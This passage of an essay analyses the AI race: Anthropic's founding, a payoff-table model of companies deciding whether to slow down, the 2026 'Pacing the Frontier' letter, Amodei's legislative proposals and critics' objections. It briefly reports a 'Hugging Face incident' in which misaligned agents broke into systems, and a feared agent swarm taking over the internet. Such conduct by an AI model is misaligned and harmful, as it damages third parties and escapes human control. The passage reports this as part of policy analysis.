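Critics of Anthropic go further and say its founders helped start the race. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several of Anthropic's other future founders published research showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. On the critics' account, other developers learned from this work and from GPT-3 itself how to make faster progress, when Google's executives were still reluctant to invest heavily in such models. The founders then created a competitor, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry.

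People in Amodei's circle helped build large models at OpenAI because they expected somebody else to build them soon anyway, and they thought that being ahead would give them time to make the models safe. Having that time depended on OpenAI waiting before it sold anything, but it began selling access to GPT-3 that same year.

Anthropic defends its own existence in similar terms. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this raises standards at other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the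 practice. He also admits a "real tension", because leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for the second race to make up for the first. He also points out that a company can raise standards from second place, as Amodei concedes. This is a good objection to leading, but not to staying close behind, because a company far from the frontier would attract fewer recruits and have only weaker models to study.

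Anthropic's bet depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. That claim was much more doubtful in 2020, when few companies were building very large language models. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that Meta had caught up with the leaders, and Google is also at the frontier. So the critics may be right that founding Anthropic sped up AI, and Anthropic may also be right that leaving the race now would barely slow anyone down.

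### Why stepping aside is fragile

A simple game shows why a company may want to slow down and still not do it. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers in the table are invented. A higher number means a better result for that company, considering both its profits and the risk of a disaster.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
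| **Company A races** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by slowing down if B slows down (10 against 7) and by racing if B races (4 against 0), and the same is true for B. Both do best if both slow down, but they can easily get stuck racing because neither trusts the other.

The table also shows how much each company must trust the other to slow down. If *p* is the probability that B will slow down, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from slowing down and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better for A only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

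More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an 85 percent chance of slowing down, and one racing company is enough to spoil the result. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four slow down is only 52 percent, so A should race even though each rival would probably have slowed down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the real situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder problem. The table becomes one if the reward for racing while the other company slows down rises from 7 to 12. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. A 5-point penalty for racing would help, because a company that raced would get 7 instead of 12 when its rival slowed down and −1 instead of 4 when its rival raced, making slowing down the better choice in both cases.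 Which game the companies are playing depends on how much their leaders fear a disaster compared with how much they want to win.

In either game, a company that promises to step aside agrees in advance to accept the payoff of 0. As OpenAI has grown, it has had more to lose by stepping aside, and it would have the most to lose close to AGI, when the clause applies.

The charter contains an answer to this. If OpenAI truly put humanity first, it would not count stepping aside as a 0, because a careful rival's success would serve its mission. But employees and partners with shares would still lose money, and in 2023 they showed that they could overrule the board. The race increases what OpenAI would have to give up to keep its promise, and amoral drift makes it less willing to do so.

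### Pacing the Frontier

Since the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies have proposed ways for all of them to slow down together. Like the earlier stop-and-assist clause, these proposals respond to the fear of a race without time for precautions.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed.

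The letter's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause.

OpenAI released a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. This is some evidence that the company's leaders share the charter's worry about a race, but neither the statement nor the letter commits OpenAI to doing anything if those tools are never developed.

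### The September calls and the November plan

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called outright for a slowdown. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

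In his essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on limits, and those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expressed support within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

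Amodei's essay of 30 November therefore concentrates on legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to require:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training.
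3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused.

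Anthropic has begun following a weaker version on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. Parekh cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. This difference is what we would expect from the payoff table, since a company can accept a short delay alone but can accept a long one only if its rivals do too.

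| Proposal | Who would slow down | Who would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-assist clause, 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No outside judge, and no limit when OpenAI leads |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Not specified | No commitment to use the tools |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Companies in democratic countries, then others if possible | Companies and governments | Mostly depends on agreements that don't exist |
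| Amodei's legislative plan, November 2026 | Every frontier developer covered by US law | Congress and regulators | Congress has not passed it, and foreign developers could ignore it |

Embedded evaluators and a government that could block training would both improve on the clause. The evaluators would help with trust, because each company could find out whether its rivals were really slowing down. The government's power to block training would deter racing, which is what escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires.

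However, none of the new proposals would require a company to give up its place in the race or help a rival. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Companies can therefore support it much more easily than the clause, but outsiders learn less from their support about what they would sacrifice.

### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses building small custom models can't. In October he made a similar complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill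 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks said it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about fixed thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any threshold, so Congress would need to move it. But this is a reason to draft the law carefully, not to reject it. Small models can also be harmful, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

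Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would prove they were only after regulatory capture. Refusing would not prove this, because in the payoff table even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will refuse to do it alone. Anthropic's delay of its next model is still a small step toward meeting the challenge.

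Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects a coordinated slowdown. He thinks market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also said a company worried about safety could pause by itself (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

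Competition probably pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, because nobody wants to pay for an agent that deletes their files. It is much less effective when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Hugging Face did not choose the models that broke into its systems, so it couldn't have protected itself by buying a safer product. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some harm of this kind, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Zuckerberg's position is also a practical obstacle, since a voluntary slowdown could fail if just one leading company refused to join.

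Other critics don't trust the companies to design the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said so. Anthropic had also called for a pause mechanism in June, days after it confidentially filed to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. But Amodei's November plan at least partly addresses this concern, because it would give the government the final decision, and he wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

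Amodei accepts that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese developers would overtake them. He wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding American models against theft. Those measures could allow a longer slowdown, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to join the global agreement he hopes for.

The plan also needs votes in Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation, and that not enough Republicans were likely to support it to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

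Until a law passes, the public has to rely largely on what the companies choose to do. The claim that neither can keep such promises is too strong, given their record. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on surveillance. Both companies made sacrifices, but neither had to leave the race. The structural argument is most convincing for promises as large as the stop-and-assist clause, which would require a company to do so.
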